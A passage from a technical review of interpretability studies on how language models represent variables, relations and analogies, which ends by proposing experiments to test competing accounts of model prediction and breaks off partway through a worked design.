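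This is the strongest evidence of abstraction in this area, because the researchers predicted specific wrong answers and then caused the model to favour them. However, their preprint covers only one model and two very simple rules, and the copying and switching-off experiments used 20 prompts each. The first two types of head also keep some information about the particular words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract.

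All three types are attention heads, so each computes a weighted average of values. If a symbolic induction head gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 to the two examples, and both carry the variable A, the average is A. The arithmetic is the same as in an ordinary induction head, but the symbolic head averages over roles instead of the words that came next, and a later head turns the role back into a word. As in the example about Anna and Ben's boat, a weighted sum works once the model has identified the roles, which is the harder part.

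### Function vectors and templates

The symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82. Eric Todd and colleagues described function vectors in 2023. When a prompt lists "Japan: Tokyo" and "Peru: Lima" and ends with "Kenya:", certain heads produce a vector that represents the task of naming the capital. If researchers compute this vector from example prompts and add it to the running vector in a prompt without examples, the model tends to do the task.

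Averaging the answers in the example would give Tokyo and Lima. Averaging information about how each answer relates to its country can give "capital of", which the model then has to apply to Kenya using what it learned in training. The weighted average selects an operation, and other parts of the model carry it out. Sahin and colleagues trained a model with little incentive to copy, and function-vector heads still developed and mattered for such tasks. They also cite a 2025 study by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt in which removing these heads harmed in-context learning more than removing ordinary induction heads.

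Sivaramakrishnan Swaminathan and colleagues had proposed a related account in 2023, in which a model learns templates with open slots, retrieves the one that fits the prompt, and binds new words to the slots. A template for the ABA puzzle would have one slot for the first and third words and another for the second. Binding "zor" to the first slot gives the answer even if the word is new. They demonstrated this in a different kind of sequence model whose workings are easier to interpret, so their evidence about transformers was indirect.

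Both accounts include roles that any word can fill, but they differ in where the pattern comes from. Swaminathan's model retrieves a template it learned in training, while the symbolic heads in Llama3-70B take the pattern from the examples in the prompt. Similarity to training texts can therefore play a larger part in the template account, because the model has to match the prompt to a stored template. But the template has empty slots, which a sum over remembered continuations could not fill.

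### When networks learn variables

Whether a network develops such variables seems to depend on the variety of its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB puzzles. They estimated the part of the internal vector that distinguishes the two rules, swapped it, and counted how often the answer switched to the one required by the other rule. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the answer almost never switched after training on 200 different puzzles, but always did after training on 100,000. With 100 tokens and two rules, it switched in 5% of cases, even though the network solved new puzzles correctly. With ten rules, it switched in 95%.

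In another experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on data in which some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B. When every token had a fixed role, networks with a small vocabulary learned which token went with which role, and failed when the roles were reversed. Networks with a large vocabulary still answered correctly. So a network may rely on the roles it has seen particular tokens in when that is enough, and learn a more general solution when there are too many tokens for this to work well.

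Like Llama3-70B, these small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but they did not develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by rotating the internal vectors so that the right word ended up where the output layer could read it. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only when the rules are more varied.

They also trained a network without attention, which receives the whole puzzle as one long vector. Swapping the rule changed its answer every time. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, and no one knows how it represents the rule. But its answers show that a network can learn to treat words as variables without the weighted averages that attention heads compute.

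## How models carry relations from one domain to another

In the ABA puzzles, the prompt contains all the information needed to solve them. Many other analogies connect things the model learned about in training, such as countries and their capitals, or planets and electrons. To complete these, the model has to represent which things correspond. Researchers have mostly looked for these correspondences in the geometry of the model's vectors, where the same relation may appear as the same step between different pairs of points.

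### Analogies as parallelograms

In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people represent concepts as points in a space and relations as differences between those points. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", one takes the step from "man" to "woman" and applies it to "king":

$$\text{queen} \approx \text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman}$$

If "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 2) and "king" at (5, 1), the answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" should be at (5, 2), which completes a parallelogram.

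In the 2010s, programs such as word2vec and GloVe learned one fixed vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Adding and subtracting these vectors completed some well-known analogies, but often only when the three words in the question were excluded as answers. Suppose "king" − "man" + "woman" gives (5, 2), and "queen" is at (6, 3). "Queen" is 1.41 away from the result, but "king" is only 1 away, so the method picks "queen" only if "king" is excluded. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that with real word vectors, too, the nearest word is often one from the question.

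The calculation is a weighted sum. If we score each candidate $w$ by its dot product with the target point, then

$$\text{score}(w) = w \cdot \text{king} - w \cdot \text{man} + w \cdot \text{woman}$$

A good answer therefore resembles "king" and "woman" but not "man". However, the sum is over the three words in the question, not over training contexts. The training text affects the answer only through the word vectors.

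### One vector for many capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a similar step inside GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. While the model answered a question about the capital of Poland, they read off its most likely next token after every layer. From layer 15, that token was "Poland". At layer 19, the feed-forward layer added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw".

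They then used this vector in a prompt unrelated to capitals, "table mug free China" repeated several times. The model would normally continue the pattern with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward layers with the vector, the model predicted "Beijing" instead. In a test with many countries, the right capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases and typically rose from about tenth place to third. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8%.

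The vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the capitals themselves. If we ignore normalisation and the remaining attention layers, adding a vector $o$ to the running vector $x$ gives token $w$ the logit

$$u_w \cdot (x + o) = u_w \cdot x + u_w \cdot o$$

where $u_w$ is the output matrix's vector for $w$. The second term doesn't depend on the country. In an invented example, the running vector for China gives "China" a logit of 8, "Beijing" 5 and "Warsaw" 1. The added vector subtracts 4 from the names of countries and adds 3 to those of capitals, so the totals become 4, 8 and 4. The added vector selects the category, and the existing association between China and Beijing selects the member. So the model may apply a relation partly by finding the most similar item of the right kind.

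### Word analogies by people and models

Similarity also predicts people's answers well. In 2020, Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that the words people used to complete analogies were easier to predict from their similarity to the third word, such as "king", than from the parallelogram. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the theory was wrong or people were not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had people rate completions of 588 of them on a seven-point scale.

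On average, raters preferred five of the six models' completions to people's, though by at most 0.18 points. For example, models completed "diary is to person as crown is to" with "monarch", which raters slightly preferred to "king", the best human answer. The advantage largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, so the models led mainly because some people gave weaker answers.

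The better the models' completions fitted the parallelogram compared with people's, as measured with GloVe vectors, the more raters tended to prefer them. Similarity to the third word did not have this effect. But that similarity was still better on average than the parallelogram at predicting which words people or models produced. That average depends heavily on a few very bad misses, and the parallelogram did better among the highest-ranked candidates.

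Liu and colleagues also tested for parallelograms in the internal vectors of four open models. Parallelograms in these vectors predicted the ratings much less well than those in GloVe vectors, with standardised effects of 0.03 to 0.09 compared with 0.19. A good analogy can therefore fit a parallelogram in one set of word vectors even if the model that produced the analogy used some other method. The test doesn't rule out that a model adds a relation vector at a single layer, as GPT2-Medium does.

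### Learning a correspondence from shared relations

Familiar word analogies may occur in training text, which makes it hard to tell whether a model worked out the correspondence. Minegishi and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of relational analogy by training small transformers on artificial facts about two sets of entities. By default, each set has ten members, and every member of the first set has a counterpart in the second. The relations match too. If relation 17 leads from one entity to another in the first set, it also leads from the first one's counterpart to the second one's counterpart. The network learns three kinds of facts:

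- *Basic facts* consist of an entity, a relation and the entity it leads to.
- *Two-step facts* consist of an entity, two relations in a row and the entity at the end.
- *Correspondences* consist of an entity from the first set, a special token $f$ and its counterpart in the second set.

Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the correspondences for testing. A transformer with one layer and one attention head first memorised the training facts, then learned to complete the unseen two-step facts, and only later the unseen correspondences.

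With ten correspondences, a tenth is only one, so a network could in principle find the missing counterpart by elimination. But elimination would work with any number of relations, and the network failed when the number of relations fell from 10,000 to 100. The facts still contained enough information to identify the counterpart, because each entity has nine outgoing relations and its counterpart shares all nine, while any other member of the second set shares fewer than one on average.

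Analogy was also more fragile than composition in other ways:

- *Training data.* With 1,000 relations, the network learned the analogy and later lost it. Removing many basic facts prevented analogy but not composition.
- *Weight decay.* A moderate amount made analogy appear earlier, and a large amount prevented it. Composition survived both.
- *Size.* Networks with vectors of 64 entries almost never learned the analogy. Those with 128 or 256 entries learned it more often, but 512 made it harder again. Deeper networks also did worse at first, until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate.

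### Distances and directions

To see how the network represents the correspondence, Minegishi and colleagues calculated the Dirichlet energy of the entity vectors:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when the vectors of counterparts are close together. During training, the energy fell substantially before the network could complete unseen correspondences.

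The network then seems to find the counterpart in a single step. Attention copies information about the source entity $e_s$ to the position of the token $f$, where the residual stream adds the two. The result is close to the target entity $e_t$:

$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

As accuracy rose, the vector for $f$ pointed more and more in the direction from source to target.

Low energy and a shared direction are different properties. Suppose the sun is at (1, 2), the nucleus at (2, 2), a planet at (4, 5) and an electron at (5, 5). Counting each pair once, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2, and adding (1, 0) takes the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. If we move the electron to (4, 6), the energy is still 2, but no single vector works for both pairs. If we instead put the nucleus and electron ten units to the right of the sun and planet, the energy is 200, but adding (10, 0) works for both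 pairs. We therefore need to measure direction as well as energy.

The step $e_s + f$ works much like the vector for capitals. If we leave out the feed-forward layer, the score of a candidate $t$ is $u_t \cdot e_s + u_t \cdot f$. The term $u_t \cdot f$ is the same for every source, so it can raise the scores of the second set but can't pick out the right member. The term $u_t \cdot e_s$ picks out that member by its similarity to the source. On this account, the network has turned relational analogy into analogy by similarity, using vectors that are similar when their entities have similar roles.

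These vectors could come from ordinary word statistics. Each set has 90 ordered pairs and there are 10,000 relations, so most relations that occur at all appear in just one basic fact per set. Counterparts are then the entities that occur beside the same relation tokens. The interchangeability mapping that Im and colleagues found early in training reflects a similar kind of overlap. Real analogies are harder, because passages about two domains may describe the same relation in different words. Performance got worse as Minegishi and colleagues changed more of the relations in one set, which made the correspondence less exact.

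### Similar signs in pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same signs in Gemma-2, a family of open language models. They wrote a prompt in which relation *a* leads from 1 to 2 and from 6 to 4, and relation *b* leads from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 7. They then matched 1 with 6 and asked for the counterpart of 3, which is 7. The version with two billion weights gave 7 a probability of 74%. This fell to 9% when they removed the symbols that marked the numbers as entities, so the ability depends heavily on the format.

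In the small network, the energy fell during training. In Gemma-2, it fell from layer to layer as the probability of the right answer rose. The same pattern appeared in Llama models and in a test with analogies in ordinary language.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about mechanisms is mostly correlational. A model could also solve the prompt more simply. Since 3 and 7 both come after *b*, it could look for the other number that follows the same letter. The vectors for 3 and 7 could then become similar only because earlier heads mix in the preceding token, as in the grid-tracing task.

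### Shared properties and the order of training

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied a simpler kind of analogy, in which a property carries over unchanged. Suppose a model learns that chairs and sofas are for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. If it then predicts that a chair is furniture, it has transferred this property from the sofa to the chair because they share another property, being for resting.

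Xu and colleagues proved three results about a simplified transformer block whose entities start with unrelated vectors:

1. *Learning all the facts together works.* Because "chair" and "sofa" have to produce the same answer about resting, training gives them nearly parallel internal vectors. Whatever the network learns about sofas then also applies to chairs. The proof requires the facts about shared properties to occur more often than the others, although in experiments equal frequency was enough.
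2. *The order of training matters.* The transfer works if the network first learns that both are for resting and then that a sofa is furniture. It fails if the network first learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, and only later that a sofa is for resting too. It knows all three facts in the end, but the two vectors never become aligned.
3. *Two-step reasoning can work in the same way.* If Anna belongs to Acme, and Acme is located in Oslo, the network can place Anna in Oslo by treating her as similar to Acme. But it also has to learn the seemingly empty fact that Acme is Acme. Without this "identity bridge", the network does not align Acme as an answer with Acme as an input.

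The second result partly follows from how Xu and colleagues set up the proof. In the later phase only the last layer learns, so the network can no longer align the vectors. They therefore also trained complete models in the usual way, with all layers learning at once. The table shows how often each model transferred the property.

| Model | All facts together | Property of sofas last | Similarity last |
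|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The order mattered in every model, but less in the three pretrained ones, which learned facts in ordinary language, possibly because they had already learned in pretraining that chairs are furniture. For Qwen-3-8B, the vectors as a whole did not clearly reflect the differences in success. The similarities followed the expected pattern only when Xu and colleagues kept just the strongest 20% of the feed-forward activations.

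The third result need not conflict with the finding of Minegishi and colleagues that composition comes before analogy and behaves differently, because the two studies used different training data. Minegishi and colleagues trained their network on 90% of the two-step facts, so it saw many examples of composition. Xu and colleagues gave theirs only the separate steps. GPT-2 completed 99.7% of the unseen combinations with the identity bridge and none without it.

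### Facts as a map

Shahriar Noroozizadeh and colleagues argued in 2025 that deep sequence models, including transformers, tend to store facts as positions on a kind of map rather than as separate pairs. They call this geometric memory.

Suppose a network learns which stations are next to each other on a railway line, and stores only those pairs. To find out whether station 2 is nearer to station 4 or station 9, it has to go through the pairs one by one. If it instead gives each station a position along the line, it can compare the distances directly, even though no training example mentioned stations 2 and 9 together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that this kind of geometry can turn a many-step task into a single-step one. They consider it hard to explain why training produces the geometry, because storing the pairs would fit the training data just as well.

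This fits poorly with the idea that a model remembers individual contexts, because each position on the map depends on many facts. But a map also provides a measure of similarity that reflects more than which words occurred together.

### Finding a relation and applying it

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) examined how language models use a relation to answer a question, which the geometry of a trained network doesn't show. They tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on prompts like "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only analogies for which the model correctly named both authors when asked directly. They also excluded analogies the model could complete from "1984 is to" alone, so similarity to the third term was not enough to produce the answer.

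Lee and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to one earlier position at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers had a larger one. They then put the vectors at those positions into words by inserting them into another prompt that asked for a description. Information about the entities was present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but information about the relation, "author of", was present much less often when the model had failed.

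They then tried to correct the errors in two ways:

- *Replacing the first pair.* They replaced "Persuasion" and "Jane Austen" with another book and author from an analogy the model had solved. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, which suggests that the model had not found the relation in the original pair.
- *Moving the relation.* For the remaining errors, they copied the vector from the second entity, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as". This corrected another 26% to 38% of them.

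The second result suggests that a model can find a relation and still fail to apply it. However, Lee and colleagues tested every combination of layers and reported the best, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is. They also tested only three relations.

In a second task, the models were given a story and had to choose between an analogous story and one that merely shared many of its nouns. Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds of story using the model's internal vectors. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, the probes averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model chose correctly, more words in the analogous story paired with a word in the original, each being the other's closest match. For example, "water" in one story paired with "air" in another, and "house" with "lungs". When the model chose wrongly,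 the story with similar nouns often matched better.

### Probing against prompting

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes found in small Llama 3 models with what the same models answered when asked. The two tasks were finding passages in Augustine's Latin sermons with parallel rhetorical structure and finding stories that illustrate the same proverb. The score is 1 if all the correct passages or stories rank above all the others.

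| Method | Parallel passages | Analogous stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing Llama 3 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Asking Llama 3 1B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Asking GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small model encodes the rhetorical parallels but can't use them when prompted, though their control test makes this doubtful. Parallel passages are usually close together in a sermon, and a method that used only the distance between passages scored 0.98. The probe may therefore have detected position instead of structure, and the prompts removed that clue by listing the candidates in random order.

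When asked to compare the stories, the small model did no better than chance. The probe scored equally low, which suggests that the model encoded little about the analogy. GPT-5.2 did far better, so some language models can do the task, but no one could probe its internal vectors because OpenAI has not released its weights.

### Stored cases or a learned map

On one interpretation, aligned vectors are how a network stores similarity to past cases. The clearest example is the later phase of training in Xu and colleagues' proof, when the network's internal vectors no longer change. What the network learns in this phase is a sum over training examples, as in Domingos's theorem, but with a kernel fixed in advance: the dot product of the internal vectors for two inputs. Suppose learning "a sofa is furniture" raises the logit of "furniture" by 4 for sofas. If the vector for chairs has the same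 length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the logit rises by 3.6 for chairs. If the two vectors are orthogonal, the logit for chairs doesn't rise.

On the other interpretation, training has produced a map that the network applies without retrieving any cases. The step $e_s + f$ adds two vectors, and neither represents a training context. The vector for capitals works for both Poland and China, so it is more like a rule than a remembered example.

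The two interpretations are compatible for chairs and sofas, because the right answer, "furniture", had already followed a similar context in training, so a weighted sum over continuations can reuse it. The correspondences are different because the held-out counterpart never follows the token $f$ in the training facts of Minegishi and colleagues. A kernel that favours contexts ending in $f$ would therefore give the right answer almost no probability. The network has to combine what it learned about the counterpart from basic facts with what it learned about $f$ from the other correspondences.

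This evidence favours the weighted-sum view for properties that similar things share, but not for relations that require a new answer. For those relations, similarity still helps to select the answer, but the model compares entities in a learned space instead of comparing the prompt with remembered passages. The origin of the relation vectors in large models is less clear, though the vector for capitals may summarise thousands of sentences that name a capital.

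## Experiments that would separate the views

Most of the findings so far fit at least two of the four views. An experiment can separate the views only if all their defenders commit to predictions before they see the results. Defenders of weighted sums have to fix the similarity measure, Bayesians have to fix the hypotheses, and defenders of learned procedures have to say which errors the procedure would cause.

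### Predicting new prompts with a fixed similarity measure

A weighted sum that exactly matches a prediction is easy to find. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, rewrote the final vector of models such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3 as a sum with one term for each token in the prompt:

$$y = \sum_i J_i(x)\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $J_i(x)$ is a matrix. The sum matches the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. But Golden gets the matrices by freezing the attention weights, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, and also freezing the other nonlinear steps. The matrices are wrong for any other prompt, even a very similar one. A sum over training contexts would be just as uninformative if we chose new weights for every prompt.

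A fair test of the training-context reading would go like this:

1. Choose several similarity measures that leave different amounts of work to the sum. They might compare shared words, vectors from a much smaller model, or the model's own vectors in its first and last layers.
2. Adjust their settings on one set of prompts, then freeze them.
3. Take new prompts that don't occur in the training text. Compute the weighted sum of continuations and compare all its probabilities with the model's.
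4. Do the same for rival methods that have the same training text and equally many adjustable settings. One rival could apply rules, and another could sort the texts into a few hundred kinds of source and average over those.
5. Train the model again from a different random start, to find out how much two runs differ.

The reconstruction in *Beyond Self-Attention* doesn't meet these conditions, because it used prompts from the training text and tested no rival methods. In a hypothetical new test, retrained copies of the model again differ by a Hellinger distance of about 0.11. The sum's distance from the model is 0.45 when contexts are weighted by shared words, 0.30 with the small model's vectors, and 0.13 with the model's own last-layer vectors. These results would count against the view, because the sum would come close to the model only by using vectors produced after most of the model's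 computation. A distance of 0.13 with the small model's vectors would be much better evidence for the view.

Under the rival views, how well a weighted sum over contexts fits the model's predictions should depend on the kind of prompt. If the model matches roles, the sum should do worse when the answer requires replacing a name. If the model has learned procedures, the sum should do worse on calculations with rare numbers. If the model infers hidden causes, averaging over kinds of source should work about as well as averaging over individual passages.

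Near-copies of the test prompts in the training text could make the weighted sum look better than it is. The sum could also fit well because any accurate model's probabilities resemble the frequencies in similar texts, however the model computes them. Running the same test on a network known to use a procedure, such as the one for modular addition, would help. If the sum fits that network equally well, a good fit to a language model is weak evidence that the model predicts by analogy.

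### Retraining without chosen texts

For a question about the slope of a line, we could retrain the model without each of three equally large groups of texts in turn:

- *Nearest contexts*, which the chosen similarity measure ranks highest.
- *Texts that share only the procedure*, such as code that calculates a slope from other numbers.
- *Random texts*, to show how much the answer changes when we remove any group of this size.

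If the weighted-sum view is right, removing the nearest contexts from the training data should harm the model's predictions most. On the learned-procedures view, the most harm should come from removing texts that share the procedure. If models use relational mapping, texts with a parallel structure should matter even if they are about something else. On the Bayesian view, other texts from the same kind of source should matter even if they don't contain the answer.

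Many texts may teach the same thing, so we should remove larger and larger shares of each kind. We should also retrain several times for each group, because two models trained on the same texts can differ. Whoever sorts the texts shouldn't know how the model answered.

### Removing two groups together

The next test compares removing two groups of passages separately with removing both. As in the kettle example, the effect of removing both needn't equal the sum of the separate effects, even if the model computes a weighted average. Suppose two groups of passages followed by "tea" each have a weight of 0.45, and passages followed by "coffee" have the remaining 0.10. Removing either "tea" group alone lowers the probability of "tea" from 90% to 82% (0.45/0.55), but removing both lowers it to zero.

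We therefore need to compare the measured effects with those predicted from the fixed weights. In this example, removing half of each "tea" group should have the same effect as removing all of one. As the total weight of "tea" falls from 0.90 to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, its probability should fall from 90% to 82%, 50% and 33%. A learned procedure might instead work almost perfectly until there are too few examples for the model to learn it, and then fail.

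This test can't easily separate weighted sums from inference about hidden causes. If all the "tea" passages come from one kind of source, removing half of them makes that source half as common, and Bayes' rule gives the same curve as a weighted sum. Small removals are also uninformative, because their effects approximately add up in almost any smooth model.

### Answers that no average of neighbours gives

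On the strict version of the training-context reading, the right answer can get at most 5% probability if contexts with 95% of the weight were never followed by it. We can test this by fixing the similarity measure, finding prompts that meet this condition, and checking whether the model gives the right answer a probability well above 5%. If it does, the strict version is wrong for that measure.

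The looser version might still allow the answer if support can pass between related tokens, as when "pond" raises the scores of words used like "fish". Its defenders would have to say in advance how much support passes. A model that matches roles should succeed when it has a parallel case to draw on, and a model with a learned procedure should succeed wherever the procedure applies. A Bayesian model should succeed if one of its hypotheses covers the case and it can compute what that hypothesis implies.

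The answer must not appear in the prompt, where an induction head could copy it. We also have to score whole answers, because a number that never occurred in training may consist of two common tokens. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since a model can learn a procedure badly. But if the wrong answers are the right answers to the most similar remembered cases, that supports the weighted-sum view.

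### Replacing the signal for a match

If a model matches a prompt with something it has learned, some internal signal must carry the result of the match. We can look for that signal, copy it in from another prompt and see how the answer changes. Take "Japan's currency:", which should lead to "yen", and "Poland's capital:", which should lead to "Warsaw". Copying the signal from the second prompt into the first has two especially informative outcomes:

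- *"Warsaw"* suggests that the signal carries a remembered continuation.
- *"Tokyo"* suggests that it carries a relation or an operation, which the rest of the model applies to Japan. The vector for capitals in GPT2-Medium worked like this.

Relational mapping and learned procedures both predict "Tokyo". The Bayesian view also predicts it if the signal represents the hypothesis that the text lists capitals, but then the model should go on to list more capitals. We have to copy the signal from a layer where the answer "Warsaw" can't yet be read, or we might only be copying the answer.

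In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran a similar experiment on two-step questions. For one about *The Lion King*, the model had to identify Simba before it could answer "Scar". When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the answer changed to "Simba". In 26 of 32 such tests across three small models, the new answer began with the intermediate name. Copying the values of random neurons never changed the answer.

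In the controls, copying the same neurons' values from an unrelated question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect is just disruption. We should therefore count as evidence only shifts towards the specific answer that the copied values predict.

In another experiment, on multiple-choice questions about capitals, switching off 12 neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and the neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly. But replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model therefore depended on these neurons but didn't use them to tell one capital from another.

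### When several mechanisms fit the same experiments

Even with good controls, an experiment may not single out one mechanism. In 28 cases, Yavuz reversed the model's preference by copying 12 neurons. In 17 of those cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in a network small enough to check every possibility. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations of its units as logic gates. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that learned several tasks had fewer. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, so these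 results may not carry over directly.

But the circuit for a task is not always unique in GPT-2 either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They found two circuits that each answered every prompt correctly but shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections.

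Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models. Some came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. Their connections differed, but the circuits found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

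To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy what had followed a token earlier in the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when given another. The method correctly found that the two behaviours used different circuits. Methods for testing whether models predict by analogy should likewise be checked on networks whose mechanism we already know.

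Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less reassuring result when he varied the method of analysis. He tried thousands of combinations of published settings on GPT-2 and recorded each resulting circuit's size and the layers it relied on most. Pairs of combinations led to different conclusions 73% of the time. The most common conclusion located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. The circuits also tended not to do the same job, unlike those that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared. Mahale tested only one model and one task, but his results are a good reason to fix the analysis in advance and repeat it with other reasonable settings.

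The choice of interpretation can be even more flexible than the choice of circuit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between their internal states can be arbitrarily complicated. They found a perfect match between an algorithm for the Mary and John task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The match can come entirely from the translation, which is the same problem as with a flexible similarity measure.

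Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a complicated translation can show that a network implements an algorithm, but argues that this may explain very little. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two results agree. If the child uses a general method, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows in place of faces. We can't predict this from a translation that works only for the original pictures.

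Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when models would answer unfamiliar kinds of prompts correctly. Features that played a causal role in the model's answers were better predictors than other features. This is some evidence that knowing a model's mechanisms can help predict its behaviour in new cases. It favours judging an account of analogy by such predictions, using translations of limited complexity.

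Another response is to make narrower claims. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the data used to find it change within set limits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. The minimum average number is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

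where $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of error and $D^*$ measures how much each trial distinguishes the actual mechanism from the closest one for which the claim is false. With a 5% risk and $D^* = 0.1$, we need at least 30 trials. If two mechanisms give the same results in every planned intervention, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials is enough.

He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models. Those claims, such as how few attention heads are enough for a task, are much easier to state precisely than "the model predicts by analogy". The formula is still useful here. Before an experiment, we can simulate the results that each view predicts and drop any intervention for which those results don't differ.

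### Following a model through training

A model might rely on exemplars early in training and learn rules later, as the modular-addition network did. To test this, we can save copies of the model at many points in training and give each copy invented words that follow one rule. Half of the words should resemble regular words in the training text, and half exceptions.

If the model relies on exemplars, it should stay less confident about the second half than the first. If it learns a rule, this gap in confidence should shrink. A Bayesian model could lose the gap too, as it becomes more certain that the rule produced the words. To test the relational view, we should also look for the point at which learning about one group of things starts to help with a parallel group.

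We should measure the gap in logits, because probabilities close to 100% leave little room for a difference. A change that looks gradual could also consist of many sudden ones, if the model learns different rules at different times. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats parallel mechanisms as a basic difference between models and people, so a model may use exemplars and rules side by side.

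Internal measurements can add to this test but not replace it. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. At each checkpoint, we could compare how complex a translation is needed for an exemplar algorithm and for a rule. But in one language model studied by He and colleagues, the number of heads needed for a task rose from two to three and fell back again in the second half of training. A change in the circuit is therefore weak evidence of a change from exemplars to rules unless the model also begins to treat new cases differently.

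The table shows how possible results of the six tests bear on each view. "Sum" means the strict version of the training-context reading, in which the similarity measure is fixed in advance.

| Finding | Sum over contexts | Relational mapping | Learned procedures | Hidden causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple similarity measure predicts new prompts almost as well as a second training run | Expected | Unlikely if roles must be matched | Unlikely for calculations | Possible |
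| Removing texts that share only the procedure does more damage than removing the nearest contexts | Against | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| The effects of joint removals follow the curve that fixed weights predict | Expected | Not predicted | Not predicted | Possible |
| The model is confident of a right answer that followed no similar context | Against | Expected if a parallel case exists | Expected | Expected if a hypothesis covers it |
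| A copied signal produces the other prompt's continuation | Expected | Against | Against | Unlikely |
| A copied signal produces a new answer that fits neither original prompt | Against | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Resemblance to exceptions stops mattering during training | Against | Possible | Expected | Possible |

### Open models and corpora

Llama, Qwen and Gemma have public weights, which is enough for experiments that copy internal signals. But their developers haven't released the full training text, so outsiders can't reliably identify the nearest contexts or retrain the models without those contexts.

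The Pythia models are better suited to these tests because they come in many sizes, have public checkpoints, and were trained on the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI has also published training data and checkpoints for its OLMo models, the latest of which are much more capable than Pythia. Tests that need a second training run can use the five models with GPT-2's architecture that He and colleagues used, which differ only in their random seed. Small models trained on TinyStories take the least compute to retrain many times.

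### A worked design with an invented calendar

Suppose we teach Pythia-1.4B about an imaginary country, Torvel, whose calendar runs six years ahead of ours, so our 1935 is its 1941. The model can't have learned this before, so we can start from the trained model instead of retraining from scratch. The numbers here are illustrative.

We first choose 40 of the years from 1900 to 1979 at random and call them the *seen* years. The other 40 are *unseen*. Choosing every second year would be a mistake, because the seen Torvel years would then all be odd or all be even. We then write 4,000 short passages:

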